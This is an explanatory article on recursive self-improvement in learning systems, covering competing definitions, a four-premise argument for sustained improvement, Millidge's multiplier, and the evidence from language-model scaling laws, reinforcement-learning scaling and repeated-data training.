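# Recursive self-improvement in learning systems: whether accuracy keeps rising with scale when new data keeps arriving

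## The argument for steady improvement and the objection to it

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes itself better, and each gain also makes it better at producing the next one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote about a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects these statements and about two dozen later ones.

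Good was reasoning about machines that nobody had built, but a more specific version of his idea applies to today's systems, which learn from data. Models have become more accurate as their builders made them larger and gave them more data, so perhaps a system that produces its own data could keep improving without its builders. Whether that follows depends on what happens during training.

### How a model learns

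A trained model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). Training changes the parameters until these probabilities, which are useless at first, become useful.

Training reduces a number called the loss. For a language model, this is the average surprisal of the next piece of text, which is higher when the model gave that text a lower probability. If the model gave the word that came next a probability of one half, the surprisal is 1 bit. At one eighth it is 3 bits, and at certainty it is zero. No model averages zero on real text, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that must remain for this reason is called the irreducible loss.

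To reduce the loss, training software computes the gradient, which is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient)

Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through all the data at every step. Practitioners therefore use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch. A training run takes a great many of these steps.

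*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines reinforcement learning as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. A chess program can learn this way from only the rules and the result of each game. Ordinary language-model training instead teaches a model to imitate text.

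A model's loss on its training data may fall only because the model has memorised that data. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, with items that play no part in training and that the system cannot change. Accuracy is the share of these items that the model gets right. Loss and accuracy tend to move together, but a model can get better at predicting text, which lowers its loss, without answering more questions correctly.

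### Four processes and one disputed term

Discussions of self-improvement often run together four processes that have little in common beyond a rising score.

When a company trains a larger model on more data, people make the improvement. They build a new language model from scratch, say with ten times the parameters and a bigger collection of text, and the old model does not change.

A model may also keep learning from a stream of data. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant that connects to a user's wearable devices, tracks sleep, activity and diet over many months, and adapts its advice. The same model changes over time, and its data come from the world.

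In self-training, a model learns from its own output. For example, a language model writes solutions to mathematics problems, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. The improved model can then repeat the cycle, but the procedure stays the same.

Finally, a system may improve the way it improves. Suppose a coding model finds a training algorithm that needs less compute, engineers use the algorithm to train a successor, and the successor is better at finding training algorithms. Good had this kind of feedback in mind, and the health assistant is not recursive in this way.

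Writers do not always keep to these distinctions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, observed in a 2026 note that everyone takes "recursive self-improvement" to mean feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, but that people agree on nothing beyond that. Some writers apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for a process that runs without people. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that many people now use the phrase for AI systems that automate AI research, whereas Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to mean a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on.

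What counts as evidence of recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) calls self-improvement recursive when an agent's outputs are of the same kind as its inputs and become later inputs. A language model that improves by training on its own text meets this definition, but not the one used by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, which requires a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

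In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" for technical purposes and instead study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up although human labour and computing power stay constant. Progress accelerates if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of further discovery by more than 1%, through all channels combined. If it raises the pace by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it raises the pace by less, growth continues at a falling rate. Their rough calculation puts present feedback below this threshold but rising. Feedback can therefore exist without self-sustaining acceleration, which is a good reason to use separate terms for the two.

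The loosest definition is of little use, since almost any technology contributes to its own improvement. The strict sense, in which each gain makes the next easier to produce, is worth keeping. But most experiments give evidence about a weaker property, sustained self-improvement, which means that a held-out score keeps rising over many rounds without growing help from people or stronger models. In each round, a system produces data and trains on it, and the trained system then produces the data for the next round.

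### The argument in four premises

The case for steady improvement goes as follows.

1. Error falls as models grow and train on more fresh data.
2. The data stays new, even when the system itself produces it.
3. Training updates turn new data into improvement.
4. The improvement lasts while further data arrives.

If all four hold, accuracy on a held-out test should keep rising as long as the system keeps getting more data and computation, and a system that can make its own new data needs no outside supply.

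Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls as model size, data or computation grows, provide a good deal of evidence for the first premise. But they describe loss, while the conclusion is about accuracy. The best-known ones also come from training many separate models on text written by people, not from following one model through repeated rounds of training on its own output. Even if bigger models trained on more human text do better, it takes a further step to conclude that a particular model will be better next month.

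That step depends largely on the meaning of "new", which here describes data containing structure that the learner has not yet absorbed but could. A model that already adds perfectly has nothing to learn from a million unseen sums with two-digit numbers. Silver and Sutton similarly write that any data source meant to replace human text must provide data that keeps improving as the agent becomes stronger, because a fixed procedure for generating it "will quickly become outstripped". Their example of success is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics, which started from around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

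The objection below mostly targets the premise that updates turn new data into improvement. This premise may seem too obvious to state, since that is the purpose of training. The fourth premise is also easy to overlook, because it matters only when a single model keeps changing. When a company trains each model from scratch, the new model has nothing to forget.

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, comes closest of any single author to stating the full argument. He claims that an agent in a closed system, which receives no information from outside, can master any desired capability if its feedback is informative and matches what an outside observer cares about, its experience covers enough ground, and it has enough capacity and computation. He illustrates this with an imagined closed system for mathematics. An agent writes proofs, a proof checker accepts or rejects them, and the agent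 earns a reward for each new verified proof of a listed statement. The agent also formulates its own lemmas and adds them to a store. In time, the system might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem.

This position paper is about what is possible in principle. Schaul acknowledges that his example, mathematics, is favourable because it has a proof checker, and most subjects have nothing similar. He also wrote in 2024 that no method then used to train language models had good enough feedback for the general case.

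Even if all four premises are true, a score can rise forever without passing a fairly low ceiling. The premises also don't imply that later gains are easier to get than earlier ones, so the argument establishes at most sustained self-improvement and leaves open whether that improvement is recursive.

### The objection: updates without a direction

The objection is that a system can keep updating itself without improving, and may even get worse. Each update is based on a small random sample, and nobody plans the path that the updates add up to. If the system also writes its own data and grades its own answers, the target changes as the system does. This objection combines three claims about "direction" that have different consequences.

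Learning can make progress even if single steps are mostly noise, as when a gradient estimated from a small batch points well away from the true one. Suppose every step contains 1 unit of movement in a constant useful direction and 10 units in a random direction, independent of the other steps. The useful movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random movement grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. After 100 steps, each totals about 100 units. After 10,000 steps, the useful movement is 10,000 units and the random movement is about 1,000. Noise of this kind slows learning but doesn't stop it. This calculation assumes that the useful direction stays the same.

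Another claim is that the path wanders over a long run, which contradicts that assumption. The direction that lowers the loss early in training may differ from the one that lowers it later, and a step that helps with this month's data may undo part of what the model learned from last month's. Still, the loss can fall steadily even along a winding path through parameter space. Wandering weakens the argument for steady improvement only if the held-out score also fluctuates, which researchers can measure.

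The remaining claim is that there is no fixed objective for the steps to follow, and here the objection has named authors. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model that trains only to reproduce its predecessor's output. Write Q for the predecessor's distribution over texts and R for the successor's. The successor's expected loss is

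H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) measures how unpredictable the predecessor's output is and D(Q‖R) measures the mismatch between the two models. Training can change only the mismatch, which is smallest, at zero, when R equals Q. The best possible result of pure self-imitation is therefore a copy. In practice the successor will differ a little from its predecessor, because it sees only a finite sample, but nothing makes the difference an improvement. A theory of self-improvement, they conclude, needs "a directional criterion" in addition to recursion.

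This result is sound but covers only a narrow case, and Zenil and colleagues themselves call their thesis narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. It does not cover a language model trained with a checker that discards its wrong solutions. If 60% of the model's solutions are correct, its successor imitates only that 60%, so the checker moves training toward correct solutions. The result also does not cover self-play, in which copies of a system compete, because the feedback again comes from outside the system. A Go program can generate every game it learns from, but the rules, which it cannot change, determine who won. Proof checkers and measured running times of programs provide the same kind of outside feedback in other domains.

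The third claim is the serious one, and its force depends on where the judgement comes from. Schaul, who is optimistic, agrees about the principle, writing that without feedback "the process is merely one of self-modification". He adds that a system can use feedback to correct its behaviour but has no comparable way to correct the feedback itself. A badly designed reward will keep steering the system wrongly for as long as it runs. Silver and Sutton would take rewards from the world, such as exam results, energy consumption or the strength of a material. These signals guide the system from outside, but each covers only a small part of what people mean by intelligence. The case that remains hard, which Zenil and colleagues point to, is improvement across many domains. This would seem to require better evaluators as well as better answers, and the more of the evaluation the system takes over,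 the less there is to stop it from treating its agreement with itself as evidence that it is right.

### Millidge's multiplier

At the end of 2022, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked readers of the online forum LessWrong, in *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, to help him work out what machine learning had shown so far about self-improvement. He took his model from a 2013 report by Yudkowsky, who had borrowed it from nuclear fission, where a chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each collision releases. Millidge's corresponding number for intelligence is a multiplier, k, which measures how much more intelligence a system can produce from one additional unit of it.

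If k is above 1, the gains grow from round to round and progress is explosive. If k is exactly 1, every gain equals the last and progress is linear. If k is below 1, the gains shrink and the total approaches a limit. For example, if the first round adds 10 points and k is 0.5, the next rounds add 5 and 2.5, and the total never reaches 20. With k at 0.9, it never reaches 100. A value below 1 is therefore more limiting in this model than in that of Cunningham and colleagues, where growth slows but has no ceiling. Millidge thought k would vary with the level of intelligence, the environment and the goal. In noughts and crosses, for instance, further intelligence soon stops helping.

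Millidge read the scaling laws as evidence that k is below 1, since they show that each equal improvement takes more data and computation than the last. That reading needs an extra assumption, because scaling laws give the return on computation, whereas k is the return on intelligence. A better model might earn money to buy more computation, which he named as his main uncertainty, or might find ways to need less. DeepMind and OpenAI also seemed to have given up scaling reinforcement learning in favour of language models, which he took as weak evidence against it. Later systems have undermined that evidence, since AlphaProof uses reinforcement learning, and so do many of the language models that now reason through problems step by step.

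Several groups showed in 2022 that a language model could improve by training on its own output. Millidge saw no reason why they could not repeat the cycle, but he knew of no work that measured how much a model gained each time. He guessed, with 65% confidence, that the gains would generally shrink with each repetition, though there might be clever ways around this. Later experiments have tested his guess.

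### What to ask of a result

Claims of self-improvement now come from board games, theorem provers, language models and the AI companies' own research. Their headline scores are hard to compare, but four questions help to compare the claims.

One successful round of self-training shows that a system can learn something from its own output, but it is little evidence of whether the tenth will succeed. Much of the earlier self-training work with language models stopped after one to ten rounds.

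Outside information can enter a self-improving system through human examples, a stronger model that grades the answers, a proof checker, or an engineer who adjusts the training recipe between rounds. None of these discredits a result. Self-improvement can be sustained with a checker that stays the same throughout, but not if the system needs more outside help every round.

In Schaul's scheme, an observer outside the system measures its performance, and that assessment never feeds back into the system. If a model's own judgement serves as both the reward and the final score, a rising score may reflect only the model's growing agreement with itself.

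Experimenters can measure Millidge's k by comparing the gains from one round to the next to see whether they shrink. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, also fit a curve to the whole course of self-training to estimate the level at which improvement will stop. However, whether the gains shrink can depend on the scale used to measure them. For example, a chess program that gains 100 rating points every round has a k of exactly 1. Against an opponent of fixed strength, equal to it at the start, its expected score rises from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85% and 91%. These gains shrink from 14 percentage points to 6, although the program is improving as fast as ever. Any test with a maximum score has this problem near the top, so shrinking gains are most informative when the system's score is still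 well below the maximum.

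## How error falls as models and fresh data grow

Researchers have measured the first premise more thoroughly than any other part of the argument. To fit a scaling law, they train language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the loss each one reaches. They then test the law by training a much larger model and comparing its loss with the prediction.

### The formula and its history

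In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model predicts) from web pages. The loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the model's size cut it by the same percentage, about 5%, as long as the model had enough data. Each doubling of the data cut it by about 6%, as long as the model was large enough. When only one of the two grew, the returns diminished. A model eight times as large needed roughly five times as much data to avoid a performance penalty.

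The curves showed no sign of bending, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Their formulas have no term for the loss at which the curves flatten, and leaving it out distorts the rest of the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted curves to six models from Pythia, a family of public language models, with and without a constant for this remaining loss. Omitting the constant changed the fitted exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls, by nearly a factor of two.

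Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the constant in. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, a and b are constants to be fitted. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of this text would have. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, since N parameters cannot represent the ideal predictor exactly. B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training, because the model has taken a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The last two terms shrink as N and D grow, but neither reaches zero.

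These runs all stopped before finishing one pass through the text collection, so the data was always fresh. The training loss was therefore a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text, because the software scored each batch before the model trained on it. The formula doesn't cover training on repeated data.

The two teams gave different advice about how to divide extra computation between model size and data. For ten times the computation, Kaplan's team recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by the same factor, a little over three. To test their advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same computation as their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better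 than Gopher on every part of a large test collection. It also correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the earlier team's schedule for reducing the step size during training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced both results and found that this schedule had little effect on the advice. It mattered more that the opening phase of training, in which the step size rises, had been too long for the small models, and that the training settings had not suited each model's size. A scaling law therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the models, and an error in the recipe can be mistaken for an effect of scale.

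### A worked example

Hoffmann's team published these constants: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The loss is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. For a model of Chinchilla's size with Chinchilla's data, the formula gives

1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as much text, the last term falls from 0.163 to 0.086 and the loss falls to about 1.86. With unlimited text, the last term vanishes and the loss is about 1.77, still 0.08 above the irreducible loss of 1.69 because the model is too small to do better. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. This probability rises to 17% at a loss of 1.77 and 18% at the irreducible loss.

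So a model of fixed size stops improving however much new data arrives. This is a problem for any version of the argument in which one system keeps learning from a stream of data. To get the loss below 1.77, the model has to grow as well. Increasing both parameters and data tenfold would bring the loss to 1.81, and increasing both a hundredfold would bring it to 1.75. Computation grows roughly with the product of the two, so these increases would take about 100 and 10,000 times the computation.

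Each equal cut in loss also requires a larger multiple of data than the last. If the original model's loss is cut by 0.04 at a time using data alone, the first cut takes 2.7 times as much text as the model started with. The second takes 4 times as much as the first, the third 10 times as much as the second, and the fourth more than 10,000 times as much as the third. No amount of text can achieve a fifth cut. Millidge, in *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, read this pattern as a sign that his multiplier k is below 1.

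The limit for a fixed size also appears when researchers follow a single model through training, so it is not just an artefact of comparing many separate models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found that each model's loss approaches a final level set by its width and depth. The remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, so halving it takes eight times as much training. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, plotted the Pythia models' loss on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The small models' loss levelled off as they trained on more tokens, while the 12-billion-parameter model was still improving.

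### How firm the constants are

The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure by reading the colour of each dot, and found that Hoffmann's constants fitted them badly. The original team had averaged a measure of error instead of summing it, which made the fitting software stop too early. One of its lead authors later confirmed this. Rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error. The table applies both sets of constants to the worked example.

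| Fresh text for a model of 70 billion parameters | Loss with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 14 trillion tokens | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| 140 trillion tokens | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| Unlimited, with unlimited parameters | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two versions of the formula predict nearly the same loss for the model that the team trained. With the corrected constants, however, unlimited data would lower this model's loss by less than half as much as with the original ones. The irreducible loss is the least directly observed number in the formula, because nobody can train a model that reaches it.

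The corrected fit still supports the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla, whereas their own published constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original paper's model sizes could be interpreted in several ways, which differed by up to 15.2%, but that the choice of interpretation did not meaningfully change the constants or the 20-to-1 ratio.

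The equation may also have the wrong form, because adding the two terms treats size and data as if they helped independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling* on two large grids of training runs and found that increasing both lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power before adding E. This reduced the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% for the largest runs in their own grid, which were well outside the range used for fitting. For the largest runs in the other grid, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, so the new formula's advantage in extrapolating that far is still uncertain. In this formula too, the minimum loss for a model of fixed size is above E, however much data it gets.

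Even with the right functional form, the data may not determine the constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extrapolated the curves to 300 times the largest computation in each set. The alternatives' estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this ambiguity comes from poor fitting, and a better search would remove it. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

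Some long-range forecasts have nevertheless succeeded. Delphi is a suite of 88 training runs that share one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs, the biggest of which used 333 times as much computation as any run in the fitting data. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average. A plain fit of Hoffmann's formula missed by 0.149, nearly as much as unlimited data reduced the loss in the worked example. The two findings are compatible because the curves are so flat at large scale that a forecast can be nearly right about the next model's loss and badly wrong about the computation needed to reach a given loss.

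The exponents also depend on the kind of data and the training method. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to a model of biological cells and got exponents of 0.81 for size and 0.57 for data. Halving the data term there takes 3.4 times as much data, compared with 12 times with Hoffmann's 0.28. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tried a method in which the model gets larger during training. At 10^20 arithmetic operations, the end of the measured range, the ordinary method would need 1.6 times as much computation to match it, and extrapolating the fitted curves gives 2.7 times for a modern training run. Better methods can thus reduce the computation needed, in this case by a factor that grows with scale. But that improvement came from researchers changing the method, so a model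 that only receives more data under the old method doesn't benefit from it.

### Why lower loss need not mean higher accuracy

The simplest reason loss can fall without accuracy rising is that many tests record only which answer the model rates most likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 10% and a wrong one 40%. If training raises the right answer to 30% and leaves the wrong one at 40%, the loss on this question falls by nearly half, but the model still gets it wrong. With a little more progress, the right answer would overtake the wrong one and the model would get the question right.

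Tests that give credit only for a wholly correct result can make steady progress on single steps look like a sudden new ability. Consider a calculation with 20 steps, all of which must be right, and assume that errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of such calculations correctly. That share rises to 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about whether scoring thresholds explain all such jumps, or whether some mark a real change in the model at a certain level of loss. When a model is already near a test's maximum score, real progress barely raises the score.

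Sometimes accuracy goes down. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse on four, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and econometrics (38.6% against 43.0%). Each of these two tests has only a hundred or so questions, so the differences may be due to chance. Larger models can also do worse more systematically, when training favors answers that the task counts as wrong. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, and a model that imitates people more faithfully may repeat the misconception more often. The TruthfulQA paper reported that larger models tended to be less truthful. Chinchilla reversed the pattern, scoring 43.6% against Gopher's 29.5% when neither model was given examples, so a decline across one range of models need not continue. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews results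 of both kinds, including tasks on which accuracy first falls with scale and then recovers.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance followed a close linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. The 39% figure is low given that many forecasts rely on this relationship, although a task can fail this criterion and still improve with scale.

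Forecasters usually predict accuracy in two stages. They first predict the loss from the amount of computation, then convert that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve that runs from chance to a maximum. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a separate S-shaped curve for each test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) disputes the assumptions that one average loss is enough to predict every task and that the curve is always S-shaped. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) also criticizes the use of average loss, arguing that it counts every token equally although some tokens reveal far more about a particular skill than others.

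Accuracy on a single test is hard to forecast. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that a small model's accuracy on one test varied considerably from one saved version to the next, and cited earlier work in which averages over several tests were more predictable. Forecasts of loss and average benchmark score also held for the method in which the model grows during training. A model of 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the computation of any run used to fit the curves, matched both predictions. Small models also often score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving the small models part of the solution, measuring how accuracy changes with the size of the hint, and using the results to predict a large model's accuracy with no hint.

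Loss seems to be a good guide to ability as long as the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes work finding that the two then correspond closely, even if the model's size, design and training settings change. A company can keep the data fixed by training ever larger models on one collection of text, but when a system writes its own training data, the data changes as the system changes. A falling loss is then weak evidence of greater ability, so accuracy has to be tested separately.

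### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Many of today's language models go through a second phase of training, reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) asked whether progress in this phase is as predictable as in the first phase. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), and the longest single run used 100,000.

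Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team set aside 1,000 of these as a held-out test. After every 100 training steps, the model tried each held-out problem 16 times, and the share of correct attempts was its pass rate. The team described the results with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint/C)^s)

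Here C is the computation used so far, the midpoint is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run s was about 1.7, so a model would make 98% of its eventual gain after ten times the midpoint computation.

For that run, the team fitted the S-curve to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the rest. The rest of the run closely matched the prediction, which had a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same half of the run gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. When the team started the fit at 5,000 hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed the same. Three repeated runs with less compute suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

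Several changes raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and overtook the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher final level, and so did larger batches. The formula that converts rewards into updates also affected the ceiling, and calculating the last layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or rescale the rewards, mainly changed how fast the model reached its ceiling. But once the team had combined its best choices into one recipe, undoing any one of them left the ceiling about the same, even the change in precision that had raised it so much in the weaker recipe.

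Despite their different formulas, the first phase of training and this one behave similarly near their limits. Close to its ceiling, the S-curve turns into a power law, and each doubling of computation shrinks the remaining gap by a constant factor, just as it does when the loss of a fixed-size language model approaches its floor. The irreducible loss depends on the text, while the pass-rate limit of 0.645 depends on the model, recipe and set of problems. The remaining 35% of attempts are failures at problems that have correct answers.

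These runs do not test the premise about fresh data, because Khatri and colleagues trained on the same problems many times. The model's attempts were new each time, but they became less useful for training. The method learns by comparing 16 attempts at one problem, so a problem that the model always or never solves produces no update. As a model improves, a fixed collection contains more problems that it always solves, which may partly explain the plateau.

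A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points to the pass rate. Both fitted the observed range almost perfectly. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed computation in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. The plateau usually appears only with more computation than most research budgets allow. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a short run with no visible plateau whether the ceiling is near or distant. The simpler law cannot hold forever, since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

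### When the test comes from another source

Most of these predictions concern test text from the same source as the training data. Kaplan and colleagues also measured their models on books, Wikipedia and other web text. As the models grew, their loss on these texts fell in step with their loss on the original source, but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount.

When Khatri and colleagues used small batches in reinforcement learning, the pass rate on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. Testing only on problems from the training collection would have missed this stall, which larger batches avoided.

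The first premise is well supported if it means that loss falls predictably, by smaller and smaller amounts, as a model and its supply of fresh data grow together, with that data coming from the same source as the test data. In all the language-model measurements behind this claim, people supplied the fresh data.

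## What makes data new to a learner

The argument's second premise requires data to stay new, meaning that it still contains structure the learner could absorb, even when the system itself produces the data. Unseen data can have no such structure. For example, no model can learn to predict the next million flips of a fair coin, so the loss stays at 1 bit per flip however long the training lasts. A large enough network can memorise one list of flips, but that doesn't help it predict the next list. Ordinary files also contain unpredictable material, such as the hashes and randomly generated access keys in configuration files (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

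Nobody expects a model to learn from random strings. It is less obvious what a model can still learn from a text it has already read, a paraphrase of that text, games generated by known rules, or its own unselected output.

### Reading a text again

A full pass through a dataset is an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what extra epochs are worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

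effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are worth as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. This multiple never exceeds 16, regardless of the number of passes.

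A text can also remain largely new to a learner that has read it once. The standard advice for a single pass over 100 million tokens is to use a model of about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss by more than half by increasing both the parameters and the number of passes 20 to 60 times, which took about 7,000 times the computation.

In their formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Yet the team saw the loss rise in some runs, including some with 44 epochs. The cause is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text that do not carry over to other text. They left this out of the formula because they expected suitable training settings to prevent it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put it in. They kept Hoffmann's formula, counted repeated tokens as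 if they were fresh, and added a penalty, which in its simplest version is

P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant and N the number of parameters. The penalty grows with each repeat, and it grows faster for a large model with little text. To test this, they took 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, and trained the model that each formula picked as best. Muennighoff's formula picked 950 million parameters and 7 epochs. A fuller version of their own picked 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and that model's loss was about 0.09 nats lower.

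Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text in each run by finding how much fresh text, read once, would have given the same loss. If a model reads 1 billion tokens four times and does as well as it would on 3.4 billion fresh ones, its 3 billion repeated tokens were worth 2.4 billion fresh tokens, or 0.8 each. In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Later epochs lowered the average, most quickly when the model had little training text for its size. With 5 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth nothing on average after eight epochs, while with 300 they were still worth about 0.65. About a quarter of the repeated runs for which they had the comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

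Their measurements also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition. Larger models do tolerate less when the amount of text is fixed. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it barely changes when the text grows with the model. For a fixed collection of 500 million tokens, the predicted loss was lowest with 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they studied, any further computation raised the predicted loss, however they divided it between a larger model and more epochs.

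Chai and Xiong used a single training recipe, and a better one moves this limit. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the text at 200 million tokens and increased the computation. With ordinary settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then raised the weight decay to about 30 times its usual value for the largest models. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero at each step, which discourages memorising. With the higher weight decay, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of a growing number of separately trained models, each with 300 million parameters, lowered the estimated limit to 3.27. The ordinary recipe would need about five times as much text to match their best combination of methods.

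Smaller changes also help. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* reports gains from changing the batch size and from cutting the text into different sequences on each pass. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that averaging several models also delays the point where further training starts to do harm. All this work used small models and little text, so the exact numbers may not hold for a commercial model. Each improved recipe in Kim's experiments still approaches a limit on how much it can extract from a fixed text.

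### How much human text remains

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for its quality and for training on it more than once. Epoch AI, which produced the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continue, language models will use up this text sometime between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters.

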